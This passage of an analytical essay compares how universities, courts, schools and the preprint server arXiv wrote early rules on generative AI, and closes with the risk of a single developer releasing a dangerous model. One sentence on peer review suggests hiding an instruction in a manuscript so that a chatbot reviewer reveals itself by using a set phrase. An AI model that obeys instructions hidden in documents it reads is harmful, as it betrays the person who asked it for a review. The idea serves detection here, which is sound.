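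Their remedy is a central government that lets districts experiment first and later imposes one of the local policies on every district. Districts then compete to have their policy chosen, which can encourage them to experiment and to pick policies that suit others. But some districts end up with a policy that fits them badly. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander calls this a "clumsy central government", one that cannot dictate much but can push states in the same direction.

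Only part of this model fits universities. There is no sign that any of them wrote unusual AI rules to stop others from copying, and many published their sample statements. They may more plausibly have waited for someone else's results, but a shortage of trials does not prove that they did. The computing instructor already had data from his chatbot's conversations with students, and he did not analyze it because he had no time, not because he was waiting for another university.

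### Fifty universities with the same arrangement

LaFrance provides the best evidence of how similar universities' arrangements became, at least in the United States. The study covers about 400 policies, web pages and other documents from the leading public university in each state, collected in January 2025 and updated that August.

| Feature | Universities (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Decisions on students' AI use made course by course | 50 |
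| Central guidance on data or approved tools | 46 |
| Sample syllabus statements for instructors | 44 |
| Students must disclose AI use | 15 |
| Disclosure recommended or left to instructors | 34 |
| Academic integrity code mentions AI | 17 |

The universities' attitudes to AI varied much more. LaFrance judged 32 to be balanced in tone, 10 oriented toward innovation, and 8 restrictive. Even the restrictive ones let instructors decide about AI in coursework.

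LaFrance explains this pattern with a theory that Burton Clark, a scholar of higher education, published in 1983. Clark's "triangle of coordination" consists of the state, the market, and academics. Academics have long controlled teaching, so instructors decide what students may do with AI. The state acts through privacy and other laws, which universities enforce centrally with data rules and lists of approved tools. In the market, universities compete for students and reputation, which may explain why some advertise their enthusiasm for AI. Ohio State University, for example, promised AI fluency for the class of 2029. LaFrance concludes that AI reinforced the existing division of authority.

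Clark's triangle describes the pattern well, but it is hard to test. If half the universities had banned AI centrally, a stronger state corner could have explained that too. The theory also does not show whether the division works well for students. LaFrance warns that it can produce uneven expectations, and that students who are comfortable questioning an instructor have an advantage when the standard advice is to ask first.

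LaFrance also considers the similarity consistent with DiMaggio and Powell's theory, and calls it convergence. But the study describes the universities at only one point in time, so it can't show that they were once less alike. Instructors were setting rules for their own courses long before ChatGPT. Every university may simply have kept that arrangement, which would explain the figure of 50 out of 50 without any learning or copying.

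Sample syllabus statements are better evidence that a practice spread, because universities had no statements on ChatGPT before late 2022. McDonald and colleagues found sample syllabi at 56% of the research universities with relevant documents in autumn 2023, while LaFrance found sample statements at 88% of state flagships in 2025. The groups differ, but 45 of the 50 flagships belong to the category McDonald and colleagues studied. Flagships may have larger teaching centers than other research universities, which could explain some of the gap, but the rest probably reflects real growth.

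### What universities passed on

Instructors could find many examples of other people's rules. Eaton's public document collected course policies from many institutions, and the teaching center at Western University maintained a collection of university policies. With these, instructors did not have to write their own rules from scratch. But readers cannot learn from a policy's text whether students followed it or what those students learned. Contributors also have little reason to report later that a rule failed, so others can keep copying it after its author has dropped it.

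St. John Fisher University's experience shows how slowly a useful lesson can spread. By the summer of 2024, according to Sabourin, the university had concluded that it could not fully prevent students from using AI, and that one statement per course was inadequate because many instructors wanted different rules for different assignments. Sabourin's account came out in 2026, after Berkeley's Academic Senate had issued its own sample statements, so the Senate could not have drawn on it. Berkeley's "Some AI" statement does leave room for variation, so Berkeley may not have repeated the whole mistake.

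Universities may also have learned from one another through associations. In July 2023 the Russell Group, which represents 24 research universities in the United Kingdom, published five principles on generative AI. Its members committed to making students and staff AI-literate, helping staff support students, adapting teaching and assessment, upholding academic integrity, and working together to share best practice. The principles gave these universities common goals and left each free to decide how to reach them, as in the first half of Sabel and Zeitlin's scheme. They did not include a measure of success or a duty to report results, so a university could share its practice without being able to show that it was the best.

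Australia came closer to compulsory comparison, because the national regulator, TEQSA, had every higher education provider submit a plan for dealing with AI. But the plans covered only what universities intended to do, and a peer review would also need results. A 2025 resource by Lodge and colleagues favored planning assessment across the whole degree. One contributor was Danny Liu of the University of Sydney, which was introducing such a system that year. This resembles Callander and Harstad's model, in which local approaches compete for central approval, except that the approval came before anyone could know how well Sydney's full system worked.

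Universities also cited one another when they dropped AI detectors. Washington State's memo named six universities that had banned Turnitin's detector in misconduct cases, and Murdoch told its students that it was aligning with other universities in Western Australia. Another university's decision is some evidence against a detector, especially if its staff examined the software carefully. But the six decisions are separate evidence only if the universities made them independently. If five of them followed the first, their decisions add little to the first one's reasons.

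Results from tests of AI detectors would have been especially useful to share because they transfer easily between universities. A rule for first-year writing at a small college may not suit an engineering school, but two universities that use the same version of Turnitin on similar essays should get similar error rates. One good test on essays typed by students under supervision would have helped thousands of universities. Most of what universities published was weaker. Vanderbilt and Washington State based their estimates of wrong flags on Turnitin's own upper limit, and Waterloo gave too little detail about its tests for anyone to calculate an error rate. Washington State's count of cases that failed at a hearing was more informative because it recorded what had happened to students under a particular procedure.

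### How many rules anyone tested

Few universities appear to have tested an AI rule in a way that would help others choose. There may be evaluations that have received little attention, but these five give an idea of what the published evidence can show:

| What changed or varied | What the evaluation measured | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| St. John Fisher's syllabus template | Which rules instructors chose | The same university in different semesters |
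| Supervised exams in Stanford's pilot | Opinions of instructors and students | No comparison of cheating with unsupervised exams |
| Course rules at the Universities of Wisconsin | Instructors' reports on learning | Courses whose instructors had chosen different rules |
| A switch from a take-home to a supervised exam | Failure rate | The same course in earlier years |
| Reagle's warning that he would check work with Pangram | Share of responses that Pangram flagged | The previous semester |

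None of the five studies assigned rules at random, and only the Wisconsin study compared different AI rules in use at the same time. Its instructors had chosen the rules themselves, so strict and permissive courses may have differed in other ways. The exam study has the most objective outcome, but it tested supervision, not the wording of a rule. Sabourin's data show in detail how instructors responded to a new template, but not whether their students learned more or cheated less. Sabourin recommends adding interviews with instructors and feedback from students, which would help explain instructors' choices but still not measure their effects.

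A convincing trial would be large. Suppose a university wants to know whether first-year students learn to write better under a ban or under a disclosure-based rule. It assigns one of the two rules to each section of the course at random and gives everyone the same supervised essay at the end. Suppose also that it wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level. If it could assign the rules student by student, it would need:

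students per rule = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

Students in the same section share an instructor, so their results are not fully independent. With 20 students in each section and a modest correlation of 0.05 between their results, the number of students needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 764 per rule. That is nearly 80 sections in all. A large state university may have that many sections of first-year writing, and ten small colleges with eight sections each could run the trial together.

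Such a trial would also take a decision away from instructors for a semester. Some would object on grounds of academic freedom, and students might complain about getting the stricter rule. These are real drawbacks, but without the trial, the rule those students got would depend on their instructor, and nobody would learn which rule was better.

### Learning, copying and independent decisions

When universities end up with similar rules, they may have learned from one another's results, copied one another's decisions, or reached the same conclusion separately. Callander and Harstad cite Volden, Ting and Carpenter, who showed that the spread of a policy is often hard to distinguish from each adopter learning on its own. All universities faced the same software, and many could have discovered for themselves that a ban on ChatGPT was hard to enforce, so their retreat from bans does not show that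 any of them was watching the others.

Timing sometimes helps to tell these explanations apart. Hong Kong Baptist University announced its ban five days after the University of Hong Kong, and also relied on its plagiarism rule. Five days was too short to learn whether the first ban worked, so if that ban influenced Baptist University, it did so as a decision rather than through its results. Baptist University may also have been drafting its own ban already.

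Universities continued to drop AI detectors after the best ones had improved, and some still cited the studies from 2023. This looks like copying rather than a response to the evidence, although a university that knew the newer results could still have had good reasons to reject detectors.

The clearest examples of learning come from universities that examined their own experience. St. John Fisher revised its template twice in response to what its staff had found. The University of Hong Kong replaced its temporary ban after a few months of work on a policy. These universities had people who knew the old rule, had watched it in use and could change it, whereas people at other universities would usually have seen only the new text.

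Copying can still be sensible. A small college where no one understands AI may do better with a large university's template than with a rule it writes in a hurry. Copying also saves time, and students may find familiar wording easier to follow. But the large university may have been guessing too, and each copy makes the rule look better established without adding any evidence for it.

### The case for local variation

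Even if universities learn little from one another, local variation has an advantage over a single national rule. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* quotes the argument that reliance on a single set of rules "exposes all to the risk of total institutional failure". In early 2023 a national authority would have had little information beyond news reports, universities' first guesses and Turnitin's own figures. It might have banned ChatGPT everywhere, or required every university to use a detector.

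Suppose any rule written in 2023 has a 30% chance of being harmful. If a national authority writes one rule for 100 universities, there is a 30% chance that all 100 get a harmful rule. If each university writes its own and their mistakes are independent, about 30 get a harmful rule, and the chance that all 100 do is practically zero. The average number with a harmful rule is 30 in both cases. Variation prevents the worst outcome, but it lowers the average only if universities with harmful rules notice that others are doing better and change their rules.

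Copying weakens even this protection. If most of the 100 universities take their rule from the same template, they can make the same mistakes together, much as they would under a national rule. A national authority would not necessarily have tested the rule first either, but it would have had more reason to pay for a trial, since it would count the benefits to every university.

Local variation did expose some failures early. In Hong Kong in the spring of 2023, anyone could compare universities that prohibited ChatGPT with one that had approved it. On the day Turnitin's detector launched, the University of British Columbia refused to enable it, and Vanderbilt switched it off that August. A national requirement to use detectors would have prevented both decisions. The regulators' record does not suggest they would have corrected a mistake so quickly. TEQSA, for example, took until February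 2024 to finish its revised guidance note on integrity.

Other universities were slow to act on these early warnings. Australian Catholic University kept its detector until March 2025. Washington State kept its own until February 2026, two and a half years after Vanderbilt published its reasons.

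## The same problem in courts, schools and research publishing

American courts, school districts and scientific publishers also wrote their first AI rules separately and in a hurry. Courts have found theirs the easiest to enforce because the most common offense is citing a case that does not exist, which anyone with a legal database can check.

### Courts

Federal judges began regulating generative AI in 2023 through standing orders, which apply to every case a judge hears. Many were reacting to *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Brantley Starr, a trial judge in Texas, was among the first to act. From May 2023, he required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. Other judges told lawyers to disclose any use of AI. By November, at least 14 federal trial courts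 had some kind of AI rule, according to LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court* (2023).

That month the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule for its filings. It would have required filers to certify that "no generative artificial intelligence program was used in drafting" the document, or that a person had reviewed all the generated text, according to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment* (2024). Many lawyers objected that existing rules covered false information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). The court dropped the proposal in June 2024, but in its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* it reminded lawyers to check their filings and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse".

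Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called the Fifth Circuit's decision not to adopt a special AI rule a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. If lawyers must check every citation anyway, a special rule mostly adds a form to sign, and it forces the court to define AI. California's Santa Clara County Superior Court, in *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as technology that lets machines "reason, learn, and act" in ways that typically require human intelligence. A lawyer could reasonably wonder whether that includes an ordinary legal search engine. A general duty to check citations avoids this problem because it applies whatever software she used.

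But courts kept receiving filings that cited invented cases, and some decided that the general duty was not enough. The Eastern District of Texas, a trial court within the Fifth Circuit, had required only people without lawyers to check AI content. It extended the rule to everyone from December 2025, after seeing "an increasing number of filings" with unchecked AI content, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

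The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, then adopted the kind of rule that the Fifth had rejected. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation they cite. If they do not, the court can strike the document, treat the affected argument as waived, dismiss the appeal, or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees. Chris Wolpert, the court's clerk, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept seeing cases where they had not, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

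The Tenth Circuit invited comments on September 18, 2026, published its final rules on November 20, and will apply them from January 1, 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules*. The court went from proposal to final text in nine weeks, which is quick compared with the months a new university policy can take. It had also been able to watch other courts try similar rules for more than three years.

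Courts still disagree about what to require. New York courts do not require lawyers to disclose AI use, but expect them to verify every citation and keep a record that they did (The Professions Cloud, *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys*, 2026). Judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, now require disclosure, after AI-drafted motions appeared in a murder case (WSB-TV, *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers*, 2026). In Connecticut, filers must check AI output independently and can lose the whole case if they do not (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). The federal trial judges in Alexandria, Virginia, plan no AI orders, but lawyers who cite nonexistent cases there should expect sanctions (Baker Botts, 2026).

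New York's approach is easier to enforce than Georgia's. If a lawyer uses AI, checks everything and doesn't disclose it, her filing looks like any other, so a judge has the same difficulty enforcing a disclosure rule as an instructor does. But a judge can check whether a citation is real without knowing what software the lawyer used.

No national rule on AI in court filings is likely soon. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that federal officials are close to shelving their main AI project because of the burden on lawyers, and because rulemaking is slow and AI is hard to define. In May 2026 the committee on evidence declined to advance rules for AI-generated evidence, which is a separate issue from what lawyers write in their briefs.

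A recent case shows how a court can find a breach without an AI detector. Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer, was suing Frontier Airlines for racial discrimination and used AI to draft her appeal. Frontier's lawyers mentioned in passing that they could not find several of the cases she cited, and the Tenth Circuit ordered her to explain, the Denver Gazette reports. She admitted using AI. In February 2026 the court fined her $1,000 and referred her to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). If the cases had been real, she could have cleared herself by sending copies.

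Frontier had to pay lawyers to search for cases that did not exist, and other people can lose more. In December 2025 the Tenth Circuit (2025) rejected an appeal by a litigant named Moore on its merits, and gave Moore's misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing it. Under the new rule, a client who never read the brief could lose an appeal because a lawyer was careless. Judges can avoid that by fining the lawyer instead. A ruling that relied on an invented case could also harm people outside the lawsuit, and Bloomberg Government notes that some judges and clerks have had problems with AI themselves.

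### Schools

Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. In early January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, New York City's education department, which runs the largest school district in the United States, blocked it on school devices and networks. The department cited concerns about learning and about the safety and accuracy of the answers. Its central office made the rule, but individual schools could ask for access.

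The ChatGPT page would not load on school computers, so the district did not need to catch anyone using it. But students could still use ChatGPT for the same homework on phones or home computers. The block therefore mainly affected students who had no other computer and teachers who wanted to show a class how ChatGPT worked.

David Banks, the schools chancellor, announced the reversal that May in an article for Chalkbeat, an education news site. Banks wrote that the initial fear had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. His argument was about students' futures, so other districts could not use it to judge whether the block had reduced cheating. The block lasted four and a half months, about a month less than the University of Hong Kong's ban. It was also easy to end, because the district only had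 to change a network setting and had no misconduct cases to reopen.

Some states have since required every district to have an AI policy but left most of its contents to the district. Tennessee passed such a law in 2024. Ohio gave its districts until July 1, 2026, and had the state education department write a model policy they could adopt. The University of Minnesota takes much the same approach by requiring an AI statement in every syllabus. Such mandates leave fewer students without a rule, but a state that collects only the policies doesn't learn what effects they have.

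Schools do have one advantage over universities. A teacher sees the same students most days and can have them write in class, so she depends less on work done at home. She can also compare a suspicious essay with plenty of writing she watched the student produce.

### Research publishing

Journals and conferences set their own rules, and several early rules lasted less than a year. The journal *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then in November began allowing it if authors disclosed it. The International Conference on Machine Learning also banned generated text in papers for its 2023 meeting, and soon had to explain that authors could still use AI to edit their own writing. This distinction between writing and rewriting also divides Australian universities.

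Rules on peer review are even harder to enforce. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health prohibited the scientists who review its grant applications from using generative AI, because doing so would give confidential research plans to an outside company. But an editor or official who receives a bland review usually cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and an author whose work was rejected because of the review has no better evidence. A conference could catch some reviewers by hiding an instruction in the manuscript that makes a chatbot use a particular phrase, but this would miss reviewers who noticed the instruction or pasted in only part of the file.

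arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, has revised its rules more often. Volunteer moderators check whether each submission is suitable but do not review it as a journal would. AI has made papers much quicker to write, and submissions roughly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The papers submitted that month generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

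arXiv tightened its rules four times in about a year, as Gault (2026) recounts. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Then, from October 1, it limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation.

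Two of these changes replaced moderators' discretion with a fixed rule. Review and position papers had never been an official type of submission, but moderators could let them in, according to The Decoder. Moderators had also decided individually when to slow down a prolific author. Such judgments were manageable when few people could write a paper every week, but AI speeds up writing papers without speeding up checking them.

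According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's one-year ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that do not exist or a chatbot's leftover note to fill in the real numbers. This standard protects honest authors, but anyone who deletes the note and checks the references will escape the ban. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

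arXiv can enforce the cap just by counting submissions, but two excellent papers use up the allowance as fast as two worthless ones. Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteers have, and that rejected papers count toward the limit. Counting them makes sense if the aim is to save moderators' time, since a bad paper takes as long to read as a good one. But an author whose paper is wrongly rejected also loses half a month's allowance. The cap applies only to the person who submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

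Submissions rose again in October, the cap's first month, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If everyone kept to the limit, at least 21,000 different people submitted a paper that month. This suggests that a few heavy users don't cause most of the growth, unless they had colleagues submit for them. The rise does not show that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen more without it. arXiv also complained less about the total than about a small group of authors who took up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. To show whether the cap has helped, arXiv would have to report how long papers now wait and how many its moderators reject.

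Because of that small group, good papers can wait days or weeks, and readers may rely on sources that do not exist. ChatAI describes a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The trend in court now seems to be the opposite. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, a data consultant who tracks invented citations in court cases worldwide, found fewer in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. The two sources count different things, but a lawyer's opponent has a reason to check her citations, while a scientist's referee is usually unpaid and may not check them.

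### When local rules work

The three institutions differ from universities, and from one another, in four ways that affect how well separate rules can work.

| Condition | Student essays | Court filings | New York City's block | Papers on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can see a breach | Rarely | Yes, if a case is invented | Only on school networks | Yes, for invented references and the cap |
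| Harm stays local | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| People can find the rule | Often not | Usually, after some searching | Yes | Yes |
| Someone records the results | Rarely | Yes | Hardly | Partly |

These entries are judgments, and some are closer than the table suggests.

**Breaches have to be visible.** The Tenth Circuit and Amarsingh could agree on whether a case existed, whereas Adelphi and Orion Newby had only conflicting detector scores. A detector's error rate matters much less when someone can check for the breach directly. But subtler misuses of AI are harder to detect than an invented citation. If a chatbot describes a real case wrongly, a judge has to read the case to notice, and if it writes a sound but unoriginal argument, there may be nothing to find. A rule-maker can sometimes regulate something visible instead. arXiv counts papers because it cannot measure effort, and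 Sydney supervises exams because it cannot watch students write essays at home. Both accept some unfairness as a result.

**Harm has to stay local.** A bad standing order affects the cases before one judge, and lawyers can show that it is unnecessary by pointing to other judges who manage without one. arXiv's cap applies to researchers in every country, many of whom have no comparable place to post their work, so a mistake there is more like a mistake in a national rule. Universities fall in between. A bad rule on essays mostly harms their own students, but patients and employers also rely on their degrees. If a nursing school let students pass without learning to calculate a dose, patients could be harmed. That is a reason for a regulator to require some supervised assessment in such fields while letting history teachers set their own rules for essays.

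**People must be able to find the rule that applies to them.** A lawyer may have to read the court's rules, the judge's standing orders and a definition of AI, which is not much better than a student's search. But she can comply with nearly all of these rules by checking every citation, and would then risk breaking only a disclosure rule like Cherokee County's. Local variation does little harm when people can comply with every version through one easy habit. Students have no such habit, because a student who avoids AI altogether gives up help that other courses allow, and a few courses require her to use it. Litigants without lawyers are worse off than lawyers, since they may not know that a court has local rules.

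**Somebody has to record what happened.** Judges publish their sanctions, so Charlotin can count cases from many countries, and any court can read how another handled them. arXiv's monthly totals let outsiders start judging the cap within six weeks. New York City publicly changed its mind but published no figures, and most universities have published even less. The first condition matters most because records are only useful if people can see breaches.

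Courts meet these conditions better than the others do, but they still do not know whether certification works. Citations of invented cases declined in 2026 before the Tenth Circuit's rule took effect, so the rule cannot have caused the decline. From January, anyone can compare the rate of invented citations per thousand appeals in the Tenth Circuit with the rate in appeals courts that have no such rule. The comparison will be imperfect because judges with a new rule may look harder for breaches, but it will be better than most of the evidence universities have, and it will cost almost nothing.

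### Mistakes that harm outsiders

Local rules protect people much less when one organization's mistake can harm everyone else. The clearest example is the release of an AI model that can do dangerous things, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. A developer that publishes such a model for anyone to download cannot take it back, and other developers' caution does not protect their customers from it.

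Suppose that each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and releases it if so. If n developers have similar models and their errors are independent, then:

chance that at least one releases = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance is 5% with one developer, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Developers who run the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the last two figures, but never below 5%. When any member of a group can act alone, the member who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

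A single body that made every decision would still make mistakes, and if it were too cautious, nobody would get a useful model. The outcome depends on whether each decision-maker can permit a release or block one on its own. If two independent reviewers both had to approve, and each had the same 5% chance of error, a dangerous model would get through only 0.25% of the time, but either reviewer could also block a safe one.

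The dispute over state and federal AI law in the United States is partly about which regulatory mistakes would affect only the state that made them. Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies operating nationwide would otherwise have to follow up to fifty sets of rules, that small firms can least afford this, and that one large state could end up setting the rules for the rest. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. When Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for chatbots and for AI that makes consequential decisions, industry groups objected that the rules could conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has been slow to act, so overriding the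 states could leave people unprotected, and that states can try different rules and correct them sooner. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the dispute was still unsettled in early December 2026. The states' argument is stronger for decisions about their own residents, such as who gets a loan, than for the release of a dangerous model, which could harm people in states that had no say in the rule.
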